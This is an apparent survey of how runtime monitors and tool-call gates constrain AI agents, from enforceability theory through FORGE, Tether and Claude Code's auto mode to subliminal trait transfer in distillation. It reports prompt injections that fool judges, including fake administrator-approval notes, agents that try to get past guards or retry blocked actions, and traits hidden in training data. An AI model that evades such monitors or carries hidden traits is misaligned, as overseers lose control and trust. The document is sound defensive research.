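A monitor with two states can enforce the no-sending rule. It starts in the state "no secret read" and moves to "secret read" when the agent opens a secret file. The second state has no transition for sending, so the monitor terminates the agent if it tries to send. Deciding what counts as sending is the hard part because, as Schneider warns, a system may contain many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden.

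The answering rule is not a safety property. A customer who has waited a week may still get an answer tomorrow, so no finite record proves a breach, and halting the agent only ensures the answer never comes. In Schneider's commercial example, a monitor can stop a seller from doing anything except serving a customer who has paid, but it cannot make the seller provide the service.

If several halting monitors watch the same program, they enforce all their rules at once, so an engineer can split a complicated policy into small parts and write a monitor for each.

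### What suppressing and inserting add

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, compared four kinds of monitor: one that can only halt the program, one that can also suppress single actions, one that can halt and insert actions, and an edit automaton, which can do all of these. They required a monitor to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeyed the rule. Without transparency, a monitor could enforce any rule by letting nothing through, and the comparison would be pointless.

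Their examples show what each power contributes:

| Added power | Rule | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing | Users must log in with authentication | Drops an unauthenticated login and waits for an authenticated one |
| Inserting | Cable-car passengers must show a ticket, before or after boarding | Shows the ticket on behalf of a passenger who boards without having done so |
| Both | Customers who take apples must pay for them, in either order | Holds back the taking until the payment arrives, then releases both |

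A halting monitor cannot enforce the login rule because either response to an unauthenticated login could be wrong. If it lets the login through, an authenticated one may never follow. If it halts the program, it may cut off a user who was about to authenticate. The suppressing monitor avoids this problem because, in this example, dropping the first login makes no difference once the second happens. The ticket example similarly depends on showing a ticket twice being harmless.

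These powers help only if the monitor may delay or alter actions. Ligatti and colleagues prove that all four kinds of monitor enforce exactly the safety properties when the monitor must let each acceptable action through before it considers the next and the program may attempt any sequence of actions. The monitor can correct a record that breaks the rule only by changing it. If the program's later actions would have put the record right, the monitor has interfered with a run that it should have left alone.

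If an edit automaton is allowed to delay actions, it can enforce any rule on runs that end, provided that a program can check the rule and the rule permits doing nothing. It holds actions back until the sequence of actions so far complies, then releases them.

In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), the same researchers found a limit for programs that may run forever. Apart from one corner case, an edit automaton can enforce a rule exactly only if every permitted unending run complies with it at infinitely many points and every forbidden one at only finitely many. They call such rules renewal properties. "Every opened file is eventually closed" is not a renewal property when there are two or more files. A program could open files 1 and 2, then close 1, reopen 1, close 2, reopen 2, and so on forever. It closes every file it opens, but at least one is always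 open, so the monitor never reaches a point where it can release the actions it is holding.

The answering rule fails in the same way in a busy office where some customer is always waiting. A more basic problem is that the monitor cannot hold back a customer's question, so it would have to insert an answer itself. This works only if the monitor has a correct answer and the customer does not mind getting a second one from the agent.

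Many of an agent's own actions are just as hard to hold back. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide to block the email. A monitor also cannot insert some actions, for instance because it lacks a secret key.

### Gates in front of irreversible actions

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) models AI agents that use tools. A gate examines each tool call before it takes effect and allows, blocks or replaces it. The theory treats a call as irreversible once the gate allows it.

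Ray's first theorem assumes that the gate always gets correct answers to the factual questions a rule raises, such as whether a recipient is on an approved list. Under that assumption, a deterministic gate can prevent every breach and leave every compliant run untouched exactly when the rule is a safety property that permits at least one run and an automaton with finitely many states, some stored values, and counters can recognise the rule's permitted histories. The automaton can, for example, keep one counter for each recipient of payments. A gate can therefore enforce a daily cap on transfers to each recipient, or a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws access.

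An edit automaton can enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", but a gate cannot. The edit automaton holds the payment until the confirmation arrives, while the gate must allow or block it immediately. If the gate allows the payment, the confirmation may never come. If it blocks the payment, it may alter a run in which the confirmation was the next step. Letting the gate substitute actions doesn't increase the set of rules it can enforce, although a good substitute can reduce the harm of a mistaken block. A payment system that lets the gate cancel a payment before it takes effect would give it some of the power it lacks, so whether a rule is enforceable can depend on the tool.

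Richer rules also become harder to check before use. Ray proves that no program can always determine whether a set of rules would ever block anything if the rules may use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero. A program can determine this for a restricted language in which counters only go up and each test compares one counter with a fixed number. That language still covers spending caps and withdrawn access.

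The theorem also assumes that blocking an action has no outside effect, which makes blocking a safe default. That assumption is reasonable for an email but not for a steering command in a moving car.

### Actions a monitor can only observe

The deadline rule is a safety property, because a breach can be identified at a definite moment, when the clock passes three hours. A halting monitor still can't enforce it, because the clock keeps running after the agent stops. Schneider noticed that a safety property can be unenforceable for this reason, and that a monitor could enforce the limit if it were counted in program steps instead of seconds. Halting the agent would then stop the count and satisfy the rule, but the customer would still be waiting.

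*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) made the gap precise by dividing actions into controllable ones, which a monitor can prevent, and those it can only observe, such as the ticks of a clock. Control engineers already used this division in supervisory control, a theory founded by Ramadge and Wonham. Their paper *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989) models a machine or a network as a generator of strings of events. A supervisor watches the string and can disable the controllable events but not the uncontrollable ones, as *Supervision of Discrete-Event Systems* explains. For example, it can keep a factory machine from starting a job but not from breaking down.

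Let K be the set of finite histories that a rule permits, counting only those that can still continue within the rule. Let L be the set of histories that can actually occur, and O the set of events the monitor cannot prevent. Write KO for all the histories made by adding one event from O to a history in K. The Ramadge–Wonham controllability condition is then

KO ∩ L ⊆ K

This means that if a permitted history is followed by an event the monitor cannot prevent, the result must also be permitted. An inclusion of this form appears in the proof of Basin and colleagues' main theorem. According to that theorem, a halting monitor for a rule exists exactly when every breach can be traced to a controllable action, a program can decide which finite histories belong to K, and the rule permits the empty history.

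The controllability condition is the counterpart of the matching condition for systems that act in steps. The matching condition requires that the control can produce every push the disturbance gives, while the controllability condition requires that the monitor can prevent every step out of the permitted set. A matched controller cancels the disturbance, whereas a supervisor lets uncontrollable events happen and only has to keep them from leading to a breach.

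In an example from Basin and colleagues, a rule forbids logins for three time units after a failure. The monitor can't control failures or the passage of time, but it can still enforce the rule because only a login can break it, and the monitor can block logins during that period.

The deadline rule fails the condition. If the clock ticks once an hour, the rule permits the history "question, tick, tick, tick" but forbids the same history with one more tick, and ticks belong to O. Making the rule stricter doesn't help, because the customer's question is also uncontrollable. A question and four ticks can break the rule even if the agent does nothing. The layer needs an additional power, such as sending an answer before the fourth tick. Supervisory control theory has an extension for supervisors that can force events.

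The no-sending rule meets the condition if the monitor intercepts every message. But suppose the agent can also load web pages, whose addresses can carry data out, and the monitor only logs these requests. Sending by that route is then in O, and the rule fails the condition because it permits the history "read secret" but not "read secret, send". If the monitor can prevent the agent from opening secret files, it can enforce a stricter rule, "never read a secret while web access is on". This rule blocks the leak at an earlier step, but it also forbids many harmless reads.

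### Permitted actions that add up to a breach

Guards for AI agents often check each tool call by itself. If the limit is $500 per transfer and $1,000 per day, three $400 transfers in one day each pass the check but together exceed the daily limit. A monitor needs only a running total to prevent this.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested such a case with a live agent built on the open model Qwen3-30B. The agent handled a calendar whose owner had consented to a limited total amount of disclosure. Each action was permitted individually, but the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the task's purpose, it still exceeded the limit in 20 of 60. A guard that tracked cumulative disclosure reduced this to zero and blocked nothing in 120 control runs. A second agent, built on Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without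 a guard, so whether the weakness leads to harm depends on the model.

The secrecy rule is different because a monitor cannot judge it from the record of a single run. In Pandey and colleagues' main example, a scheduling assistant may tell colleagues when its user is free, but not why the user is busy at other times. Suppose the assistant offers slot 10 when a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, but slot 11 when the same busy slot is a confidential interview. The user is free at both times, so either message is fine by itself. Only comparing the two runs shows that the offer depended on the hidden reason.

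A rule of this kind concerns a set of runs, and computer scientists call it a hyperproperty. If two finite runs are always enough to prove a breach, it is a 2-safety hyperproperty. Pandey and colleagues state the rule for every pair of runs t and t′:

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

Here low(t) is the ordinary inputs, including the declared purpose; hi(t) is the sensitive context; and obs(t) is what the agent discloses. The function D keeps the part of the sensitive context that the agent may use, which in the example is whether each slot is free. The function α keeps the features of the disclosure that matter to the policy, such as which slots the agent offers. Choosing D and α takes human judgment, and a poor choice changes what counts as a leak.

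The condition always holds when t and t′ are the same run, so no single run can break the rule. A monitor that judges runs one at a time and never flags a compliant run therefore can never flag anything. This theorem follows almost directly from the definition, which counts an alarm on any single run as false even when the agent leaks.

Another of their theorems, about agents that behave partly at random, matters more. It assumes that the monitor sees the ordinary inputs, the permitted part of the context and the disclosure from one run, but not the secret or the agent's behaviour in other cases. Whatever the monitor observes, an agent that ignores the secret and an agent that uses it could both have produced that observation, so any fixed response to it is wrong for one of them. The theorem does not cover a monitor that also reads the agent's written reasoning, where it might find a remark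 about the interview. Comparing runs makes detection possible but not certain, since a finite sample from a random agent gives only statistical evidence.

Pandey and colleagues had nine language models judge the two calendar runs one action at a time. Eight blocked nothing in 30 trials each, and the ninth blocked something in 3 of 30. This was expected, because the steps they approved contained no sign of a leak. All nine blocked every attempt to forward data that the rules openly forbade. When the same models received both runs together, eight flagged the leak in all 30 trials, but Llama-4-Maverick did so in only 17. A monitor therefore needs access to the right evidence, but that access may not be enough.

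Pandey and colleagues surveyed six published guard designs and found that none compares one run with another, though they judged the designs from their descriptions and did not run the code. They also audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 by varying only the hidden reason across 80 calendar runs. They found no leak, which puts the leak rate below about 3.7% with 95% confidence. An early analysis had suggested a leak, but it had counted a chance difference in wording when the offered slots were identical.

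A system can also prevent the leak without detecting it. If the component that writes to colleagues receives only the free and busy times, its message cannot depend on the reasons. In terms of the matching condition, this puts the control where the secret enters. It requires an extra execution, and the agent loses any legitimate use it could have made of the rest of the calendar.

The four rules thus come up against different limits:

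| Rule | Blocking monitor | Monitor that can also insert actions | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sending | Enforces it if it intercepts every way to send | The same | Control over every sending route |
| Answering | Cannot enforce it | Can, with a correct answer to send | No finite record proves a breach |
| Deadline | Cannot enforce it | Can, with a correct answer in time | The clock causes the breach |
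| Secrecy | Only by over-blocking | Only by over-blocking | No single run proves a breach |

### What over-blocking buys and costs

Over-blocking means enforcing a stricter rule in place of the intended one. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information flow do this. The no-sending rule is an example. If the agent sends nothing after it reads a secret file, and the secret reaches it in no other way, its messages cannot depend on the file's contents. A two-state monitor can enforce this rule and guarantee secrecy, but it also blocks every harmless message the agent would have sent afterwards. A monitor can always over-block to enforce a safety property, because forbidding additional runs, even all of them, never violates the property.

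The same trade-off arises when the monitor is unsure of the facts. For example, a model that has to judge whether an email contains personal data will sometimes be wrong. Let β be the share of violations that it misses and α the share of acceptable actions that it blocks. Ray applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result from statistics, to show that with fixed information there is a lowest possible α for each β. No combination of judges working from the same information can get below that minimum, though more informative evidence can lower it.

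Missed violations accumulate over a run. If a run has H steps, a share q of steps are violations, and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one violation gets through is

R = 1 − (1 − qβ)^H

If a run has 50 steps, one in ten steps is a violation, and the judge misses 5% of violations, then R, the chance that it misses at least one, is about 22%. Lowering R to 5% requires a judge that misses only about 1% of violations.

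An engineer can set the judge's threshold from a sample of known violations to keep the average miss rate below a target. The guarantee holds if the violations met in use resemble those in the sample. Ray tried this with 23 judges on 97 legitimate instructions and 35 attack goals. For a target of 5%, the method set every judge to block everything, because only half of the attacks were used for calibration, and 17 or 18 examples are too few to certify a 5% miss rate however good the judge is. For a target of 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the attacks but blocked 78% of the legitimate instructions.

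The guarantee also fails if an attacker can change the text that the judge reads. If an attack raises the miss rate by at most η per step, the bound on the risk grows by Hη and soon becomes useless. For 8 of 11 judges, a short note claiming administrator approval raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points at a fixed threshold.

Ray then ran a small agent 949 times under each of three conditions: no gate, a light gate with a 7-billion-parameter judge, and a strict gate with a 3-billion-parameter judge.

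| Gate | Tool calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 45 | 25.4% |
| Light | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| Strict | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The strict gate stopped most attacks, but the agent completed about 29% fewer tasks. The light gate's effect on attacks could be due to chance. Much of the strict gate's success probably came from how many calls it blocked. If it had blocked 78% of calls at random, an attack that needs one particular call would have got through 22% of the time, so about 10 of the 45 attacks would have succeeded. Another of Ray's tests supports this explanation. It used pairs of identical actions that differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool's output. The three-billion-parameter judge rated the unauthorised version as riskier about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The larger judge did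 so 97% of the time.

A block can also change what the agent does next. Ray compared runs of 389 tasks with and without the strict gate, and found that 34 attacks succeeded only without it and 5 only with it. For the light gate, 29 attacks succeeded only without it and 22 only with it. If the runs were repeatable apart from the gate, blocking one call sometimes led the agent into an attack it would otherwise have avoided.

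Recordings of an agent running without a gate cannot show how it will react to being blocked. Ray proves this with two hypothetical agents that behave identically until something blocks them. After a block, one stops safely and the other may attempt a new violation. The gate has to intervene more often to keep the second agent safe, and an engineer can discover this difference only by running both agents with the gate in place.

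## Checks on an agent's tool calls in practice

A customer asks an airline's AI agent to cancel a booking. The agent looks up the reservation and writes a request to run a cancellation tool, with the booking number as its argument. The booking doesn't change until the software around the model passes that request to the airline's database. A check before then can stop the request, whether the agent misread the policy, accepted a false story or followed instructions planted in an email. Such a check can therefore cancel a forbidden change to the database, provided that leaving the record alone does no harm.

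### What the checker receives and how it decides

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, use the simplest kind of checker, a fixed rule that takes three inputs:

g(tool, arguments, database state) → allow or reject

Each of their gates is a short program that checks one rule. The cancellation gate, for example, looks up the fare, the timing, the insurance and whether the customer has already flown part of the trip. It doesn't call a model or change anything. If it rejects the request, the agent receives the reason instead of the tool's result and can plan again.

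Other rules, such as a ban on sending anything after reading a secret file, also need the history of the run. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, applied rules such as "no payment without an earlier approval" to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also 29.3% of harmless runs overall and 79.2% of those in banking. The precision of such rules is limited by what the record contains. These recordings contained no approvals, so a rule about unapproved payments flagged every payment.

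When a rule can't be written as a formula, a second language model can judge the tool call. It can interpret a vague request, but its judgment may vary between runs.

### When a block rescues the task

Reddy and colleagues tested their gates on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark that simulates customers and scores the final state of the database. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even if the written policy forbids it. The agent, built on the small model GPT-4o-mini, had the policy in its instructions but still often broke it. In 78% of its failures, the database ended up wrong but no tool returned an error, so neither the agent nor an operator was alerted.

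Four gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 trials. A repeat with 750 new trials gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. Blocking helped because a forbidden cancellation would have ruined the final state, and no later step would have repaired it. On the 26 tasks where a gate fired, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be due to chance. Nearly half of the trials on those 24 tasks failed without making a call that a gate could block.

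The researchers also compared each blocked request with the correct solution to the task:

| Gate | Requests blocked | Blocked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation must meet the policy | 161 | 161 |
| Agent must read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 |
| Baggage must match the allowance | 42 | 2 |
| Passenger count must not change | 9 | 9 |

They credit the cancellation gate with almost all of the improvement, but their removal test supports this only weakly. Removing that gate from a set of five lowered success by 2 points, while removing any one of the others raised it by 3 to 6 points. The passenger-count gate never wrongly blocked a call, yet success rose by 4 points without it, so differences of this size may be noise.

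In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with gates handled this correctly in all 16 trials, while agents without them did so in at most one of 16. The gates helped because they use the booking record rather than what the customer says. In another task, the agent repeatedly got the same rejection and failed all five trials.

With the stronger model GPT-5.2, the success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers ran that test only once, and results got worse on three tasks where gates fired. In a retail version, where the tools already refuse forbidden requests, gates did not improve results. Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates and tested them on the same tasks, and some of the gain may come from the explanation given with a rejection rather than from the block.

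### Tracking where data came from

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built FORGE, a policy engine that records each message, tool call and result as a point in a graph. An arrow connects each event to the later events it may have influenced. Rules in Datalog, a logic language designed for databases, then pass labels along the arrows:

- An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event.
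- An event carries a secret if it is sensitive input or depends on an event that carries one.
- FORGE denies an action that sends data outside, is tainted and carries a secret.

Suppose an agent reads a supplier's document containing planted instructions, opens a confidential file and then tries to email an outsider. Both labels reach the email, so FORGE blocks it. If the agent had read only public documents, the same email would go through. The arrows stand for possible influence, so FORGE will sometimes block an email that the secret did not affect.

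The choice of policy matters as much as the engine. Palumbo and colleagues tested two policies on AgentDojo with a GPT-4o agent. The context policy, taken from the earlier system FIDES, blocks consequential actions once the agent has read anything untrusted. Their own provenance policy checks individual arguments, so the agent can still send money to an account the user named. In every row of this table, the agent also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results. An attack counts as a failure if FORGE stopped its tool calls.

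| Check | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| List of allowed tools, chosen by a model | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, context policy | 0.3% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE, provenance policy | 0.2% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The provenance policy stopped almost every attack, but the agent completed about a quarter fewer ordinary tasks. On τ²-bench, where a forbidden action tends to make the task fail anyway, average success across three more capable models instead rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks, although one of the three did slightly worse on each.

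An attacker can also target the record of where data came from. In the runs that Kekatos and colleagues replayed, one planted line made a simple provenance check miss 94–99% of the cases it would otherwise have flagged. Tying each value to the lookup that produced it fixed this without reducing detection.

### Running a command before allowing it

A coding agent writes shell commands and scripts, and a checker often can't tell from the text of a command which files it will change. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026), from a team at Google and Google DeepMind, therefore runs each command first in a disposable layer over the file system. It records the program's calls to the operating system, holds its network requests at a proxy, and translates what it observes into 11 abstract actions, such as "read", "copy" and "upload". If the policy allows all the resulting actions, Tether makes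 the changes permanent and sends the requests. Otherwise, it discards both. Tether can therefore hold back an action until its effects are known, which an ordinary gate can't do.

Tether also keeps a sensitivity label for every file. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it and repeats the upload. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and blocks the second, because the report file received the inventory's label when it was overwritten.

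Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. They proved that seven properties hold for sequences of actions of any length, including that data labelled secret never leaves the local network. The proofs cover the abstract actions, but testing is needed to check whether Tether translates real commands into the right ones, and the tests found gaps. An agent instructed to get past Tether succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version and in none against the third.

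They then replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks of coding and system-administration work. Tether blocked all 344 attacks and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). Fifty of the wrongly stopped runs involved changes to protected files that the task had not called for, and 17 came from commands, such as a search through every folder, that opened secret files. The attack result covers only runs in which Tether could trace and model every action. The team also refined the policy by testing it on benchmark traces, so new tasks would probably produce more errors.

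### A model that approves commands

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user before running most commands. In auto mode, a classifier makes most of these decisions instead. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. This means the agent can't argue for its request, and text planted in a web page doesn't reach the classifier. Like Anthropic's text filters, the classifier works in two stages. The first is quick and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons at length about whatever the first flagged.

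On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the second stage cut wrongful blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%. The full system missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for them could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission.

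Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode with human approval. Users had been approving 97% of permission prompts. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, the organisers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, whereas auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so developers whose own work is at risk might do better. In a separate test, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent with planted instructions succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But fewer than one in a thousand succeeded without auto mode, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves.

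Sistla and colleagues ran the classifier on the same recordings as Tether, which gives a comparison from outside Anthropic, though from a competitor:

| Checker | Attacks blocked, of 344 | Harmless runs blocked, of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto mode, standard rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto mode, given Tether's policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

The 9.7% is consistent with Anthropic's 0.4%, because the first is a rate per run and the second is a rate per tool call. Wrongful blocks accumulate over a run, just as missed violations do. At 0.4% per call, a run with 25 checked calls has about a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block.

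### After a block

A useful rejection explains what is missing. In a test of FORGE on a drug-safety system, agents needed a supervisor's approval before querying a government database. Blocked agents were told to request approval, did so and tried again, and all 15 trials ended with the right answer. When auto mode blocks a command, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, control returns to the user.

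Recovery is often much worse than this. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, with the same model acting as agent and checker. The checker intervened in up to 94% of runs, but in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks ended both successfully and within the rules. After the checker had rejected something, the success rate was at most 21%, and close to zero on the harder retail tasks.

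Differences between the layers may explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Reddy and colleagues. Sah and colleagues' checker let the agent's last proposal through after three rejections, so it delayed some violations without preventing them. Many violations also involved customer identifiers the model had made up, and a fixed rule that looks identifiers up in the database could stop those.

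Recovery also depends on whether the task needs the blocked action. In a small pilot for *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), every attacked run in which the check blocked something still completed its legitimate task, because the task did not need the malicious action. In two harmless runs, the check blocked an upload that the task required, and neither run recovered. FORGE's provenance policy shows the same difficulty on a larger scale. Of 151 unattacked AgentDojo runs with at least one refusal, 36 completed the task.

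Some agents repeat a blocked request. In *Permission Denied* (2026), a third of 2,051 coding trials under strict security settings had at least one denial, and trials that ran into the network block averaged 10.5 network denials. An agent may also try another way to reach its goal after a block, although Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, rate the certainty of the evidence for this as very low.

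### What lies outside the channel

The airline gates and FORGE check an agent's tool calls but not its final reply. Under FORGE's provenance policy with reminders, 10 of 4,745 attacks still had an effect, and in all ten the agent's answer promoted the attacker's hotel. FORGE could not block these because no tool call took place. Tether checks commands and auto mode's classifier checks actions, so neither would catch a false report of finished work, and stopping one requires a filter on the text of the reply.

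*A wrong but permitted choice.* In three other AgentDojo runs, without reminders, a planted instruction led the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris. The hotel was in a trusted catalogue and the dates were the ones the user wanted, but no rule compared the price with the user's limit. The airline's cancellation gate checks whether a booking qualifies for cancellation, but not whether the customer wants to cancel it. Tether cannot recognise harmful code in a file that the agent is allowed to edit. Among the replayable runs that Sistla and colleagues left out of their main test, 28.2% on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other required someone to judge content in this way. Auto mode doesn't send edits inside the project folder to its classifier, on the grounds that developers can review them later.

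*Tools without a check.* FORGE covers agent frameworks and common web libraries, but not a program that opens a raw network connection. Reddy and colleagues' gates apply only to the airline tools they intercept. Tether does not track what happens inside databases or background processes, though it can forbid both. Auto mode skips the classifier for tools on its safe list and for commands already allowed by narrow rules in the user's settings. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) describes a guard that protected certain files from an agent's editing and writing tools, but the same changes went through when the agent used a shell command. The guard could not reach this failure because it did not cover the shell.

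Checks on tool calls miss failures that no rule covers. A rule set in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* blocked all 6 prohibited test actions and none of 14 legitimate ones, but missed two further cases because its rule checked only where a request was going. The call contained the missing information, so the fault was in the rule rather than the channel. The airline gates cover four rules from a much longer policy, and FORGE and Tether likewise enforce only rules written in advance.

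Translating a written policy into formal rules also introduces errors. Palumbo and colleagues had a model translate the airline policy five times. Success on three held-out tasks ranged from 67% to 100%, compared with 100% for the handwritten version. Most failures came from translations that required a reason or a fresh confirmation for every cancellation. Unlike fixed rules, auto mode's classifier can apply a general instruction to a case nobody listed, but it also misses cases its instructions cover.

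### Whether one enforcement point is enough

For many uses of software agents, a check on tool calls covers the harm that matters most. The damage happens when a record changes or data leaves, and the check runs before then, with access to the same database as the agent. Checks remain useful with more capable models, as Reddy and colleagues' gates still fired in 43 of 250 trials with GPT-5.2. Anthropic argues that an imperfect classifier can still be valuable, and compares it with users who approve nearly everything. But it recommends that people review the actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

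Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single enforcement point can certify an agent as safe. They divide safety into three questions: whether the plan matches the user's intent and the rules, whether the agent is fit to act in its surroundings, and whether its movements are physically safe. The information needed to answer each question becomes available at a different time.

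Their example is a care robot with instructions to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone's rest. Before the robot moves, a check can confirm that the plan includes the water and avoids rest periods. An up-to-date picture of the building is needed to know that Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure and that the corridor to Room 12 is dim enough to require a lower speed. A controller has to verify that the robot keeps to that speed while it moves.

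They propose one layer for each question, with an estimated probability that each layer's guarantee holds. If the three probabilities are p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

P(all three hold) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

even if the layers tend to fail together. Three layers at 99% each give at least 97%. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that estimating these probabilities from an agent's actual runs is an unsolved problem.

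Their argument is convincing for robots, because permission to drive to Room 12 does not guarantee how the drive will go. It is less convincing for an airline agent, which has no physical stage and whose environment is mostly a database that the check can read. They also accept that one component could do the whole job if it reproduced the three stages internally, so their claim is about checking at several times rather than using several programs.

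A user's intent is hard to determine even when everything happens in software. The hotel booking went wrong because no rule captured what the user wanted, and auto mode's misses were typically mistakes about what the user had permitted. If the user never made the limits clear, more information about the call or the database would not show what the user wanted or permitted. The layer could ask the user, but frequent approval requests led users to approve 97% of them.

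## Errors that enter in training, memory and other agents

Blocking a forbidden tool call protects the record the call would have changed, but it doesn't remove whatever led the agent to make the call. If the cause was a single misreading, little harm remains. But an agent that picked up the behavior from training, a note it saved or an example in another agent's work may attempt the same call in its next task.

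An output filter cannot change a model's weights, which stay the same while the model runs. However, some intervention layers can edit memory and shared files.

| Where the error enters | What it changes | What remains after a block on the output | Where a correction could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model's weights | The tendency | The data, or further training |
| Another agent's work | The text that the agent reads | The example, for the next reader | The shared record |
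| The agent's own notes | What it reads in later tasks | The stored error | The memory |
| A copy run elsewhere | Nothing in the model, but the copy has no layer | The whole failure, since nothing blocks it | The weights, before release |

### A trait that passes through a filter on meaning

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a trait of the teacher even if the outputs never mention it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the design on open models in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, because outsiders can no longer fine-tune the OpenAI models in the original paper's main experiments.

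The researchers instruct the teacher model to love a particular animal, then ask it only to continue lists of numbers. It writes 30,000 continuations. A filter discards anything that isn't a correctly formatted list, and 10,000 of the remaining lists become the training data for the student, which starts as a copy of the model behind the teacher. They then ask the student for its favourite animal. A control student gets the same training on lists from a model that had no such instruction.

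The results for animals broadly matched the original ones. The method also passed on preferences for politicians. One student built on Qwen2.5-7B named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But the effect varied widely. Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on the number lists for those animals. Gemma3-4B showed smaller effects than Qwen, and Ministral-8B showed almost none. Replacing the number lists with chess moves weakened the effect without removing it.

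The filter worked as intended, and the lists contained no words. Inspecting each list more closely would have helped little, since a simple classifier trained to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from control lists scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Small differences may still add up over 10,000 lists, so comparing whole datasets might reveal what no single list shows, just as comparing two runs can reveal a leak that neither shows alone. This would require a clean dataset from the same model.

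*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traced subliminal learning to a steering vector. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations by roughly one fixed vector. This shift makes the teacher talk fondly about cats and, through an accident of its weights, slightly changes which numbers it tends to produce. A student with the same weights can predict those numbers a little better if it learns the same shift, which also makes it fond of cats.

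This explains why subliminal learning is most reliable when teacher and student share a base model. In a model with different weights, the same numbers don't correspond to the same vector. When Blank and colleagues steered a different model, OLMo, with OLMo's own vectors for the same traits, it got worse at predicting Qwen's number lists. Traits can still pass between different models if the teacher answers a broad enough range of questions, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026).

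Blank and colleagues also tried two ways of cancelling the trait. Removing the vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote the lists prevented nearly all of the transfer. After training, resetting the student's activations along the learned vector to the original model's values removed more than half of the trait-related behaviour. A correction to activations can therefore partly cancel an error that entered through training, even though it doesn't change the weights, whereas a text filter could only block the answers that mentioned cats.

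Subliminal learning may be uncommon in ordinary development. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found it only with LoRA, a method that saves compute by leaving the model's weights fixed and training a small add-on to them. The effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues likewise saw traits transfer only with add-ons. The effect also depended on the opening instruction. After training under Qwen's standard instruction on lists from a teacher model that favored wolves, student models named wolves in up to 50.4% of answers under that instruction, but in only 12.9% with no instruction. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. Cloud and colleagues did find the effect through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI doesn't disclose the training method it uses.

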